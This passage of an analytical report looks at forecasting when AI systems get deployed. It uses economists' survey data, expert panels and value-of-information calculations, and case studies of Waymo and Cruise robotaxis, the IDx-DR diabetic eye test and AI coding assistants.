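| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
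| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last two rows add up to the first-order share of capability, which the previous section calculated from models. Learning whether progress had been rapid would remove only about 5% of the variance in GDP growth for economists. Economists' disagreement is even more one-sided, with 16.1% of the variance coming from disagreement about effects and 0.3% from disagreement about progress. Disagreement about progress accounts for less than 1% of the variance for every group, outcome and year that Karger and colleagues report.

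The method can give the opposite answer when capability really does matter. Their appendix has an example with two forecasters:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Each forecast also has a standard deviation, of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise. The shares can then be worked out by hand:

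1. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%.
2. A thinks rapid progress four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast gets four times the weight in that scenario. The combined growth forecast is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. By the same reasoning, it is 2.24% if progress isn't rapid.
3. The gap between the scenarios is 5.36 points, so the variance between them is 5.36² × 0.25 × 0.75 = 5.39.
4. Each forecaster's chance of rapid progress is 15 percentage points from the average. Disagreement about progress therefore contributes 5.36² × 0.15² = 0.65, and the other 4.74 is uncertainty about progress.
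5. The variance within the scenarios is only 0.66, which makes the total 6.05.

Capability accounts for 89% of the variance here, including 11% from disagreement about capability. The share is much smaller in the economists' answers because they expect growth to be only about one point higher if progress is rapid, while the standard deviation of their combined forecast is 1.5 points.

A rougher check doesn't need the formula. One economist might give the slow scenario a 60% chance and the rapid one 7%, while another gives them 17% and 20%. These are the quartiles of the economists' answers, so the two disagree considerably about AI. If both accept the median growth forecast for each scenario, they expect overall growth of 2.3% and 2.6%. But among economists who all assume rapid progress, the middle half of the growth forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap more than four times as wide.

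### Why the 5% may not apply to a launch

Economic growth depends on recessions, population and trade as well as AI. Even in the slow scenario, where AI should matter least, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts runs from 1.5% to 2.2%. Some of the disagreement about "effects" is therefore disagreement about these other factors.

The dates also make capability's share look too small. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so systems that arrive in 2030 can't affect it. The 2050 forecasts assume a level of progress by 2030 but don't specify how AI develops over the next twenty years. If two economists expect different progress after 2030, the calculation counts their disagreement about capability as disagreement about effects.

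Adoption seems to depend on capability far more than growth does. In the economists' median forecasts, generative AI assists with three times as many work hours in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Karger and colleagues didn't collect the ranges needed to split the variance for this question, but capability's share of it would probably be well above 5%. The question about work hours is the survey's closest to a deployment milestone.

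The scenarios are also broad. Two people who imagine rapid progress may have different machines in mind, and that difference would again count as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think this made a limited difference, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. The analysis also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides some of the effect of capability. Separating them, using the medians in the table above, would raise capability's share of the variance in growth from 5% to about 8%.

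Karger and colleagues had to combine those scenarios because they asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the overall forecast and for the forecast under rapid progress. They calculated the variance for the other scenarios by subtraction, which sometimes gave impossible results. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 50% chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points for growth in that scenario but only 2 points overall. The rapid scenario alone contributes 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 to the variance, but the total is 2² = 4, so the other scenarios would need a negative variance. They say that between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions were incoherent, depending on the question, though their appendix lists between 6% and 16% as dropped. Dropping these distributions may understate the importance of capability, since the problem is most likely to affect people who give rapid progress a high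 probability and are very uncertain about its effects.

These problems make the 5% a poor estimate for any particular deployment, but they do less to weaken the broader finding that people who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree widely about what follows. A forecaster could apply the same design to driverless freight, using a precise test of the trucks in place of the scenarios and a launch date in place of the growth rate.

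### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite view by comparing published estimates. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Karger and colleagues quote his explanation: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly it will spread or how well it can replace human work.

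The lowest estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, shows how hard the two are to separate. It assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks in the American economy, which is roughly a claim about capability, and that 23% of those will be profitable to automate within ten years, which is about cost. Together these leave 4.6% of tasks, which is why the effect is so small. If AI could help with every task, the estimate would rise from 0.07 points to 0.36. If every task in the 20% were profitable to automate, it would rise to 0.31. Changing both assumptions gives about 1.5 points. These figures are rough because the formula is meant for small changes, but the two assumptions matter about equally.

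The highest estimates rest on a different account of growth from the one that yields 1.5 points. In a model by Korinek and Suh, growth reaches 18% a year because plentiful machines replace scarce workers. Cunningham could fairly reply that growth gets that high only because they assume AI will be able to do all work within 20 years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* similarly lists "which jobs can AI actually automate?" first among three questions that divide economists.

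But an estimate from a model isn't always what its author believes. The 30-point figure comes from a model by Epoch AI. Cunningham quotes the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he doesn't expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years. A list of published models may therefore exaggerate how much people disagree, especially about the assumptions that modellers vary most.

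The survey tests Cunningham's explanation more directly. If economists disagreed mostly about AI progress, those told to assume rapid progress should have given growth forecasts much closer to the high estimates. Their median forecast for 2045–2049 was 3.5%, and the AI experts' was 5.3%, both far below 18%. However, the survey included few people with the most extreme views, and its rapid scenario stops short of full automation. Beliefs about AI capability may well separate the forecasters who expect explosive growth from everyone else, while beliefs about AI's effects explain most of the disagreement among the rest.

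### A panel that forecasts every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also took part in the economic survey, started a panel that can show whether experts' views converge as evidence comes in, which a single survey can't. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It includes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The panel answers new questions every month for at least three years, and from the second year it will also repeat old ones. Each question has detailed rules for deciding the answer. Payments depend partly on accuracy, under scoring rules that reward people for reporting what they believe.

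Panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for most quantities, so Murphy and colleagues can apply the law of total variance to the answers. Across the first three surveys, 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. A randomly chosen panellist's forecast would therefore show about half of the variance, and its standard deviation would typically be about 70% of the panel's, because √0.49 = 0.7. Consulting one expert from each profession would not reliably reveal the disagreement, because computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on average, and most of the disagreement was within each group.

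Disagreement has a much larger share here than in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth, where it was about 16%. This is probably because GDP growth has a long and fairly stable history that every forecaster can start from, whereas the panel was asked about new things such as AI companionship and the share of work that AI assists. A first-time deployment is more like the topics the panel was asked about, so a forecaster should expect experts to disagree about it a good deal.

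The split of 49% and 51% doesn't separate capability from adoption, because it covers both kinds of question and doesn't fix the level of AI progress. A partial test comes from February 2026, when the panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey. Karger and colleagues report that the panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in their own sample. Yet both groups' median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5%. The groups contained different people, and raising the probability of the rapid scenario by ten percentage points should add only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. Still, the result fits the finding that economists' views of AI progress have little influence on their growth forecasts.

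The panel's first survey asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%, but this is a predicted share of votes. Someone certain that 23% would choose that scenario could give the same answer as someone very unsure of the vote. Neither answer shows how likely the respondent thinks rapid progress is.

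### Choosing what to find out next

A forecaster who can investigate only one prerequisite needs to know which answer is likely to change the forecast most. The value of information measures this by weighting each possible change by its probability. For a yes-or-no event such as a launch by 2030, let P be the present chance and g the chance that the news is good. One simple version squares each change and divides by the present variance:

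[g × (P after good news − P)² + (1 − g) × (P after bad news − P)²] / [P × (1 − P)].

The result is 0% if the news can't change the forecast and 100% if it would settle the question. This is the same first-order share as before, applied to an event that either happens or doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives driverless freight on a new route a 30% chance of launching by the end of 2030, and can investigate either the safety record or the trucks' capability. (The numbers are again invented.)

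| Subject of the news | Chance that it is good | Chance of launch after good news | Chance of launch after bad news | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety record | 40% | 60% | 10% | 29% |
| Capability | 80% | 36% | 6% | 7% |

The calculation is (0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2²)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.06/0.21, or 29%. In both rows the two possible forecasts average 30%, as the martingale property requires.

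Bad news about capability would lower the forecast further than bad news about the record would, to 6% rather than 10%. But bad news about capability is unlikely, and good news would change the forecast little because the forecaster already expects it. The record is therefore worth investigating first, unless that would take more than about four times as much work as investigating capability. The record also ranks first if the forecaster measures uncertainty by entropy, a logarithmic measure from information theory, instead of squaring the changes. The shares are then 24% for the record and 7% for capability.

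Experts can help to find these questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each one to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree arranges such events in branches, with new probabilities after each one.

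McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight raters, all superforecasters or people with similar records, then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their forecasts if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information as a percentage of its maximum. They compared 13 of the questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and 9 of the 13 scored higher than all 10.

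Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For questions settled between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even the best question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and governments respond ineffectively, scored only 6.3%. Most scored far less, so the raters were unlikely to learn much about extinction from any single answer.

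Questions about capability milestones scored poorly. A popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%, while one about deep learning revenue, taken from the interviews, scored 1.68%. But the raters were sceptical of AI risk and seemed to care more about evidence of actual harm. The concerned experts valued questions about advanced capabilities, and about whether developers can make AI systems behave as intended, more highly.

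The ninefold advantage is less impressive than it sounds because the popular questions on forecasting sites were chosen out of interest, not for what they might show about extinction. The scores also depend on how eight people expected to react to news, and their real reactions may differ. The interviews took a lot of work, so for a freight forecast it would be more practical to ask a few people in trucking, insurance and regulation what would change their minds, then write one or two questions from each conversation.

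### The 69-year gap between two survey questions

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If that were right, the survey would imply a delay of 69 years between capability and deployment.

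But both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. They differ mainly in that one asked about tasks and the other about occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Consistent answers would therefore put the date for occupations no later than the date for tasks. Respondents may have thought of routine tasks when they read one question and of the occupation hardest to automate when they read the other.

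Other results also suggest that wording strongly affects the answers. According to Sarma and colleagues, asking about the same milestone in different ways can move the date by 10 to 15 years. The gap is also unstable, having shrunk by 35 years since a survey one year earlier, when the dates were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart. New AI systems might have convinced researchers that the technology was advancing faster, but they seem unlikely to have removed 35 years of delay in hiring, regulation and investment.

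The subtraction would be doubtful even with perfect wording, since medians, unlike averages, don't generally add or subtract.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a more practical question, forecasting when most panellists will agree that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

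The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057. This calculation is approximate because it treats the median answers as if they came from one person.

The new definition includes commercial availability and a limit on cost, but a company could meet both without any customer replacing a worker. It also leaves out physical jobs, so the date isn't directly comparable with either 2023 date. The published results don't include a new forecast for the full automation of labour, so they can't show whether the 69-year gap has changed.

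A survey could measure deployment delay better by asking the same people about the same job. For example, they could estimate when a truck will first be able to drive a named route as safely as a person, and how long after that a company will carry paying freight on that route with nobody on board. Asking for the delay directly, with a range, avoids subtracting one median from another.

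## What held back driverless cars, medical AI and coding tools

Surveys record how long people expect deployment to lag behind capability. Driverless cars, medical AI and coding tools have existed long enough to show how long the lag has actually been and which prerequisite caused it. Of the three, driverless cars have the longest record of dated forecasts.

### Driverless-car forecasts from the 2010s

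Early forecasts put mass adoption of autonomous vehicles in the 2020s, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Some of the best known came from companies that planned to supply the cars or rides: Ford, Waymo (formerly Google's self-driving project), the ride-hailing company Lyft (through its co-founder John Zimmer) and Tesla (through its chief executive, Elon Musk).

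| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial use in 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022 without launching one |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Driverless cars made 0.27% of all US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Just over 4,000 cars and about 70,000 trips a day in late 2026 |
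| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First paying passengers in 2025, with a Tesla employee in the car |

Permits explain little of the delay. Musk had allowed for them, saying he expected approval in some places but not everywhere. In 2020, Tesla lacked a car that could drive safely without supervision. Even in Arizona, which explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside from 2018 and required little paperwork, no company opened a driverless service to the general public until Waymo did so near Phoenix in October 2020.

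For most of the 2010s, the technology itself held back deployment, and these forecasters were wrong about the subject they knew best. They aren't a representative sample, because companies have reasons to sound optimistic and people remember the worst misses. Still, their errors show that forecasters can misjudge the technology as well as overlook the other prerequisites.

How much of the delay in driverless cars counts as technical depends on how capability is defined. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars. If that ride counts as the arrival of the capability, the next five years went into reliability, but if the car must be able to carry the public every day, the capability arrived in 2020.

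Waymo's forecast also overestimated both fleet size and trips per car, and better driving alone would not have corrected either. The forecast was for 20,000 cars to make a million trips a day, or 50 each. Waymo's present fleet is a fifth of that size and its cars make about 18 trips each a day, roughly a third of the forecast, which together account for the fourteenfold shortfall.

### Permits, and how Cruise lost one

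In August 2023 a California regulator allowed Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That was nearly three years after Waymo's public launch near Phoenix. The gap probably reflects both California's stricter rules and the time needed to make the cars good enough for San Francisco, which is a harder place to drive. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix.

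Cruise lost its permission after eleven weeks. On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

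One crash damaged Cruise's safety record, then its permit and then its funding, but it barely affected Waymo, which kept its permits and continued to grow. A forecast of "driverless taxis in San Francisco" was still true at the end of 2023, even though Cruise's taxis had stopped running there and never returned. Nobody could have predicted when the crash would happen, but a forecast for a single company should have allowed for the possibility of one.

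### What Waymo's safety record measures

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Its published percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
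| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The Waymo counts come from crash reports that federal rules require, and they include crashes that were other drivers' fault. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven, adjusted because Waymo's cars drive more in some parts of each city than in others. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which would not change the conclusion.

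The 95% figure is less certain because it rests on three crashes. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report, and two missing reports of serious injuries would lower the figure to 91%. The category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't measure how the cars compare on deaths alone. Proof on deaths would take 275 million death-free miles, and Waymo's total mileage has only now come close to that number.

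Critics mostly object to what the comparison leaves out. Analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Total harm can also rise while the crash rate per mile falls. Waymo's rate is falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

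Crash rates also don't count cars that stop in the road without crashing. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that turned off the traffic lights. Many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road, and the remote staff who help them could not keep up. The cars made almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day, and people had to move about 60 cars manually. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that a typical delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

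Reliability estimates that treat each trip as an independent trial don't account for events like the power cut. A million successful trips on ordinary days provide little evidence about a day when one cause stops hundreds of cars at once.

### Losing the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, and lost permission a year later. The sequence shows how a prerequisite can come undone:

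- **May 2026:** Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones.
- **June:** It recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the fault, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.
- **End of July:** Freeway rides began to return.
- **5 November:** Three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame.
- **6 November:** A car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.
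- **11 November:** The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, and that the ban will last until it shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault. Waymo lost the prerequisite of permission, but it has to improve its cars' capability to get that permission back, so better legal representation would not help much.

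Waymo says the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its injury statistics. The human benchmark doesn't cover freeways either. The DMV acted because cars kept driving into places where people were working, which it called an "imminent hazard". A forecaster who considered the safety requirement met in mid-2026, based on 271 million miles, would have been relying on evidence about different roads and a different kind of failure.

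A forecast that Waymo would launch freeway rides in California by the end of 2025 came true, but a forecast that it would be offering them in mid-November 2026 did not.

Losing access to freeways reduces Waymo's service but doesn't end it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, estimates from state data that Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August, when freeways were closed to it or only partly reopened, down from 315,000 in June. In September the figure rose to a record 357,000. The freeway pause had already begun by June, so it can't fully explain the drop in July and August.

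### From permission to profit

In May 2024 Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. By early 2026 it was giving more than 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and had expanded from a few markets to 15. That tenfold rise means rides doubled about every seven months.

Growth has since slowed. In California, which accounts for perhaps two-thirds of the rides, the weekly record set in September was only about 8% above the previous peak in April. The company still makes no profit, according to GSMinfo, and its Jaguars retail from $57,000 each, not including the sensors.

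Empty driving adds to the cost of driverless rides. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. For each mile with a passenger, the cars drove 1.92 miles in total, up from 1.70. If a mile costs the same with or without a rider, each passenger mile became 13% more expensive. The share of empty miles may have risen because the fleet grew faster than demand, or because cars were being prepared for new areas. Remote staff also had to help about four times per 100 rides, and this work grew with the miles driven, whether or not anyone was in the car.

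On surface streets, cost and demand now look more likely than regulatory permission to limit Waymo's growth. The autonomous-vehicle industry leaders surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* also ranked high cost as clearly the biggest obstacle, with uncertainty over liability and regulation in the middle. They pay for development, so they may give cost more weight than a city official or an insurer would.

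### How the forecasts have moved

McKinsey runs its survey every two years, which makes it possible to see whether the expected dates are getting closer.

| Milestone | Expected date in 2023 | Expected date in the latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 |
| City pilots of driverless private cars | 2030 | 2032 |
| Viable fully autonomous trucking | 2031 | 2032 |

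Every forecast date slipped, but about two years passed between the surveys, so the expected wait for large-scale robotaxis still fell from six years to five, and the wait for driverless trucking from eight to seven. Only the wait for pilots of private cars stayed the same, at seven years. The experts also raised their estimates of the cost of developing driverless trucks by 50% to 60%, which may be why the trucking date slipped even as the first trucks went into service in Texas.

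A shift to later dates doesn't prove bias, since even a well-calibrated forecast moves later while the event hasn't happened. But if the next two surveys also move every date a year or two later, that will be strong evidence that the experts are too optimistic.

The World Economic Forum's April 2025 paper forecasts large robotaxi fleets only in select cities over the next decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is bolder, and Murphy and colleagues report its median forecast that autonomous vehicles will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. Both forecasts could be right, because ride-hailing is concentrated in large cities.

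Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024, when driverless cars had 0.27% of the ride-hailing market, which implies a total of about 56 million trips a week. If the total hasn't changed much, 500,000 rides a week is about 0.9% of the market. To reach the forecast 20% by the end of 2030, that share would have to double 4.5 times in four years, or once every 11 months.

Recent growth has been both faster and slower than that. Rides doubled about every 14 months on average over the two years since late 2024. If that pace continued, driverless cars would have roughly 10% of the market at the end of 2030. If rides instead doubled every seven months, as they did in 2024 and 2025, driverless cars would take the whole market by then. The forecast therefore looks somewhat high on the latest figures but quite achievable.

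At today's rate of about 125 rides per car each week, serving a fifth of the market would take about 90,000 cars, 22 times Waymo's present fleet. They would cost about $5 billion at the Jaguar's retail price, though cheaper models, busier cars or competitors such as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox could change that figure considerably.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reports that experts expect autonomous vehicle deployment to be "still limited" in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure needs and regulatory pushback. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, so this probably isn't separate evidence. If "still limited" refers to the same 20%, it describes a share more than 70 times that of late 2024.

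### An eye test that needs no doctor

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them "within five years". Mulvany (2022), in *A good overview of challenges in adopting AI in healthcare*, points out that six years later medical schools and hospitals were still training them. Hinton was forecasting capability, but his advice about training assumed that deployment would follow at once.

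Bengio and colleagues write that healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors before they are widely used. The estimate rests on a single 2022 Brookings Institution article, so it is better to treat it as a rule of thumb than as a measured average.

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, photographs the retina and diagnoses diabetic eye disease in a primary-care clinic without a doctor looking at the image. Patients with a positive result go to a specialist, and the rest come back for another test in a year.

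| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | A Google study of a different system finds sensitivity above 96% and specificity above 93% on stored photographs |
| 2017 | IDx-DR completes its main trial, with 900 patients |
| April 2018 | The US Food and Drug Administration authorises it |
| 2020 | American standards of diabetes care recognise AI screening |
| 2021 | Doctors get a billing code for it, and national payment begins |
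| 2019–2023 | Fewer than 5% of diabetic patients have AI-based screening |

*Advances in Structural and Functional Retinal Imaging and Biomarkers for Early Detection* describes the Google study. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR's own trial found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 200 patients in every 1,000 had the disease (an invented figure), the system would catch 174 of them, miss 26, and send 74 healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. A trial has to measure these rates before the system is used because nobody in the clinic will notice the 26 missed cases at the time.

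Payment delayed this system more than authorisation did. Authorisation came within about a year of the trial, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Payment took another three years, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. Until then, a clinic could legally use the system but had no standard way to charge for it. Liability might have caused a further delay, but the manufacturer accepted it by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional, so it may not be available for other products.

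The formal prerequisites were in place by 2021, four years after the trial. That is within the range Bengio and colleagues give, but their range is for widespread use, which had not followed. The figure of under 5% comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* and partly reflects the two years before the billing code existed, so the share at the end of 2023 may have been higher. The manufacturer also reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. Even so, a forecaster who added five years to the 2016 result would have expected routine use in 2021, which was too early.

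The obstacles that held the system back after 2021 are harder to identify. A clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it, and change how it handles diabetic patients, while part of the benefit goes to the specialists who no longer see healthy people. Unlike an approval or a billing code, these steps have no date that a forecaster could look up, so they are easy to leave off a list of prerequisites.

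### Why coding tools spread faster

AI coding assistants became widely used among software developers within one to four years of release, according to Bengio and colleagues. The condition for when a system is worth using, p > C/(v + C), explains much of this speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct suggestion saves a developer five minutes and a wrong one takes half a minute to read and reject. The assistant is then worth using if it is right more than 0.5/(5 + 0.5) ≈ 9% of the time, so developers could benefit from it even when most of its suggestions were wrong.

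That depends on developers catching the mistakes. If they missed 2% of the wrong suggestions and each of those took ten hours to repair, the average time lost to a wrong suggestion would rise from half a minute to 12.5 minutes, and the required success rate would rise from 9% to 71%. Developers already had compilers, automated tests and code review to catch human errors. Driving has no equivalent, because a passenger can't check a turn before the car makes it.

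Coding assistants also had no gatekeeper. No regulator approves code suggestions, the tools run on computers that developers already own, and whoever releases the software stays responsible for it. Some employers hesitated over copyright and confidentiality, but one company's refusal did not affect the others. In the terms used earlier, each developer had a separate route to adoption. By contrast, one California department can close every freeway in the state to Waymo's service in a day.

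### What the contrast can support

These three cases suggest that a forecaster can't predict deployment by adding one standard delay to the date a capability arrives. The delay was short for coding assistants, even though they made many mistakes. An accurate AI eye test still had few users years after its approval. Driverless taxis first needed better technology, then permission, and now, on ordinary streets, they mostly need better economics.

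It is much harder to say which difference between the cases mattered most. Errors by driverless cars and the eye test had serious consequences and both products needed permits, whereas coding assistants needed no permits and their errors had minor consequences. Because the two differences always occurred together, either could explain the whole contrast. Regulators usually require a permit because errors have serious consequences, so more cases chosen at random would often have the same problem.

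These systems also differ in how closely people supervise them. A person decides whether to accept a coding assistant's suggestions, while a robotaxi and IDx-DR act without anyone checking. It is fairer to compare coding assistants with driver assistance, where the driver watches the road and can take over. Experts in McKinsey's survey think that developing, testing and validating the software for lower levels of automation might cost four to seven times less than for robotaxis and driverless trucks. The largest group, 49%, now expects supervised systems to dominate the mass market for private cars in 2035. In the 2023 survey, 52% expected the market to move to systems that let the driver stop watching at least some of the time. Part of the apparent gap between software and cars may therefore come from comparing supervised AI with unsupervised AI.

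The measures of success also differ. A developer who accepts a few suggestions a week counts as a user of coding tools, but driverless taxis are judged only by their share of all trips. Progress on driverless cars would look much faster if the test were the share of San Franciscans who had ever taken a driverless ride.

Researchers draw opposite lessons from such evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, some expect deployment to speed up once organisations see real productivity gains and fear falling behind their competitors. Others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however good the technology is. Coding tools fit the first view and the eye test fits the second, so each view may be right about some industries.

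AI agents that change a bank's payment software with no human review would be a better test of whether permits or expensive mistakes explain the delays, because they need no permit of the kind a robotaxi does but their mistakes could be very expensive. If banks adopt them as quickly as developers adopted coding assistants, permits probably explain more of the delay in driverless cars and medical AI. If banks hold back, expensive mistakes are enough to cause a delay even when no regulator has to approve the technology. Bengio and colleagues doubt that the 80% success rate common in capability forecasts would be high enough for AI to work alone in many professions.
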